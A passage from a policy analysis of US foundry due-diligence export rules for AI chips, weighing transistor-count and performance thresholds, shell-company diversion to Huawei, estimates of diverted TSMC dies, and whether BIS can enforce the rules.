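The Ascend's TPP is based on a vendor figure of 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, listed on EvoKernel's specification page *昇腾 910B*. The B300's TPP comes from the research group Epoch AI, as do both numbers for the phone row, which are the 137-square-millimeter area of a Huawei phone processor and the 224 million transistors per square millimeter of TSMC's N3P process. No company makes that exact combination, but it shows roughly how many transistors a phone-sized die would have on a current process.

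### False alarms

Apple's M3 Max has more transistors than Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion, but less than a tenth of the H100's TPP. The TPU v4 has about 200 TPP per billion transistors, compared with around 10 for the M3 Max. Transistor count is therefore a poor guide to AI performance when the chips have different purposes.

If the designer of the phone-sized die had to rely on the transistor count, the die would fail in 2026 by the area method but might pass on a count from the layout file. Under the 2027 limit, it would pass by either method.

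Older processes produce a different kind of false alarm. Epoch AI puts the largest die a foundry can make at about 850 square millimeters, so a single die can't reach 30 billion transistors on any process with fewer than 35 million per square millimeter. TSMC's 16-nanometer process has about 29 million. It is also hard to build a 3A090.a chip from a single die on such a process. Nvidia's V100, its flagship data center chip of 2017, used a refined version of TSMC's process and reached a TPP of only 2,000, with a performance density of about 2.5.

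BIS has some reason to include the 16-nanometer node, because a packager could still combine several dies. But a transistor count would clear every 16-nanometer chip packaged as a single die. In November 2026, foundries lost the option to clear Chinese designers' chips this way, and Morales reports that the change threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, warned in 2025 that the rule reached further than the industry expected, because the government could deny the export of an ordinary 16/14 nanometer chip only because it lacked a reliable attestation.

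### Misses

The TPU v4 is the most important counterexample. Google used 6,144 of these chips to train PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022. With a TPP of 4,400 and a performance density above 7, the chip clearly falls under 3A090.a, but its true transistor count is 8 billion below the limit.

Published transistor counts are not always comparable. Intel counted 995 million transistors in the circuit diagram of its Sandy Bridge processor and 1.16 billion in the layout, 17 percent more. Adding 17 percent to Google's figure would still leave it under 26 billion.

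The area method would catch the TPU v4 unless its die is much smaller than Google's upper bound, so much depends on when a company may use the layout file instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered that method "to adjudicate edge cases" but didn't define an edge case. An area count of 33 billion clearly qualifies, but 55 billion doesn't in any ordinary sense, and if foundries read the rule that way, most of this gap closes. BIS could settle the matter by setting an area count above which companies may not rely on a layout count.

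The higher limits for packages without HBM leave a smaller gap. The L4, a data center chip for running AI models, uses ordinary graphics memory, and its true transistor count would be under the limit from 2029. Large AI chips without HBM would still exceed the limit. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI believes uses slower memory because HBM is scarce, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each. At Epoch AI's figure of 113 million transistors per square millimeter for the chip's Chinese manufacturing process, the two dies together would hold about 90 billion transistors.

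The rule would almost certainly have stopped the order that reached Huawei through Sophgo if the order had come in under Sophgo's own name. A designer headquartered in China can't vouch for its own chip, and the area count was twice the limit. The result is less certain with a layout count, but the foundry would also have had to package the die itself outside China or send it to an approved packager, and either company would have seen the HBM placed beside it.

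### How independent is the packager's count?

An approved packager can measure the dies and count how many go into a package. It can't see which process made them, so it has to get the node, and usually the transistor density, from the foundry. Its attestation is therefore good evidence that nobody has added another die, but a much weaker check on the foundry's own numbers.

Density is also open to interpretation. BIS defines it as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per square millimeter, without specifying the kind of circuit, although memory cells and logic have different densities. Epoch AI gives 113 million for the leading process of the Chinese foundry SMIC, but also reports Huawei's figure of 155 million for its 2025 phone chips. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, which makes it unclear which one to use. A die of 230 square millimeters has 26 billion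 transistors at the lower density and 36 billion at the higher. Publishing a density for each node would remove the choice between such figures.

Note 1 requires no further count once a chip has left the packager, and the count doesn't prevent a buyer from connecting many finished chips. Huawei already links 384 of its own Ascend chips in its CloudMatrix system, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's equivalent, to make up for weaker hardware. The performance density test partly allows for this, but the transistor count does not.

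### Hidden owners and truthful datasheets

A company with a concealed Chinese owner could avoid the transistor count by passing as an authorized designer, since the government doesn't vet those in advance. In the same month as the foundry rule, BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List in a related action, 14 under China and two under Singapore. The additions show that BIS was looking for intermediaries outside China, but not how many it missed.

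CSIS's analysis of the AI race predicted that the approved list would make it "likely" impossible for Chinese AI companies to get chips above the limits from TSMC, even through complex shell company arrangements. It also described a risk that a designer on the list would act as a pass-through for Huawei because the revenue was so large. Its forecast about TSMC is more persuasive for listed designers, who are few and well known, than for authorized ones.

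A foundry could spot a false performance figure for a huge die surrounded by HBM. It would have more trouble noticing one for a large processor without HBM, because legitimate chips such as the M3 Max also fit that description.

A datasheet can also be accurate while the customer's identity is false. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei was still using shell companies to have server processors and network switches made at TSMC, and that existing customer checks and red flags were insufficient. A server processor normally falls well below the 3A090.a limits, so an accurate datasheet from an authorized designer would overcome the presumption. The violation would be supplying Huawei, which is on the Entity List, and no transistor count or performance figure would reveal it.

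The evidence is mixed on who made the Kunpeng 930, a Huawei server processor that a user of the social network X took apart in 2025. Wccftech, a hardware news site, attributed it to TSMC's 5-nanometer process. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, noted that other sources suggested a different manufacturer. It also noted that SMIC's newest process reportedly has a transistor density between those of TSMC's 6-nanometer and Samsung's 5-nanometer processes, so density alone can't easily identify the manufacturer. Even if TSMC made the chip, the teardown wouldn't show whether it shipped the dies before or after the rule took effect.

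### How many dies reached Huawei

The published estimates of AI dies diverted from TSMC all concern orders from before the rule:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 2 million dies | Government officials |
| Patel and colleagues | More than 2.9 million dies | SemiAnalysis's own data |
| House Select Committee on China | "Millions" in 2023 and 2024 | None given |
| Epoch AI | About $500 million of wafers | None given |

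The numbers are roughly consistent. CSIS estimates that one wafer holds about 80 of these dies. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. Two million working dies would mean a yield of half, and 2.9 million would mean nearly three quarters. Both yields are plausible for such a large die. However, the sources may have relied on some of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

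These figures show how much a single undetected customer can obtain, but not whether the lists have prevented a repeat. In its full letter, the House Select Committee on China warned of "another SophGo-like export control failure" if foundries treated the rule as lapsed, but that was a prediction.

### What has happened since January 2025

Huawei's stockpile makes recent teardowns hard to interpret. SemiAnalysis reported that the US government, TechInsights and others found TSMC dies in every Ascend 910B and 910C they examined. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. A TSMC die in a chip that Huawei assembled in 2025 could easily have left Taiwan in 2024, so finding one is not evidence that the rule failed.

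Patel and colleagues expected the stockpiled TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch AI projects that the remaining foreign stockpile will be used up by the end of that year. After that, a TSMC die in a newly designed Huawei AI chip would be much stronger evidence of a leak.

Huawei's current designs fit the view that it has lost TSMC as a source of AI dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950, probably because SMIC's larger dies have too many defects. But TSMC cut ties with Sophgo and the Commerce Department issued its order on AI chips for China in late 2024, before the lists, and either event could explain the change.

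Production totals are even less useful for judging the lists. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and both Epoch AI and Patel's team identify HBM as the tightest constraint. Huawei could therefore have obtained more foreign dies without being able to finish many more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that US controls force all Chinese AI chip production into factories in China, but that is a judgment on the controls as a whole, and the approved lists are a small part of them.

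A lack of new cases is only weakly reassuring. A study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treated the Ascend 910B as made in China before the origin of its dies was known. Only a physical teardown corrected that impression, and teardowns may become rarer. China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List over its reporting on the TSMC dies, according to American Affairs, a US policy journal.

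Enforcement cases don't show whether these checks can expose a disguised chip either. The TSMC investigation concerns orders placed before the rule, and the smuggling cases mostly involve finished Nvidia chips. CSIS cites press interviews with participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which had completed deals worth more than $100 million. Buyers with access to such a network don't need to deceive a foundry to get chips.

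No public study appears to isolate the effect of the lists. The closest is a 2025 assessment by CSIS's Fang-Wei Lin, the former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas. They concluded from the text of the rules, before BIS stopped enforcing one of them, that the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule together closed most of the earlier loopholes, although they also described export controls in general as "speed bumps". Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about six months later, based on what they believed Huawei was still getting. Neither analysis compares what foundries shipped before and after the lists, which would require records that only the companies and BIS have.

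### Can BIS check what companies tell it?

In March 2025, CSIS reported that BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million. Those employees handle all dual-use exports, and chips are only one of hundreds of categories. The $215 million increase that the industry has supported would more than double the budget.

Lin and Harithas doubted that BIS could handle the information the two rules would generate, though much of their concern was about the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas, which are now gone. The remaining work is still demanding, because BIS has to read the foundries' quarterly reports, trace the owners of unfamiliar designers, and occasionally test whether a datasheet is true. Testing requires chip engineers and sample chips, and BIS has not said how many of either it has.

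BIS's handling of other cases has also drawn criticism. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on the Singapore investigation involving Nvidia, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it. That case concerns where finished chips went, so it bears more on the agency's capacity than on the lists. More direct evidence about the lists is that BIS doesn't appear to have approved any new designer or packager in almost two years.
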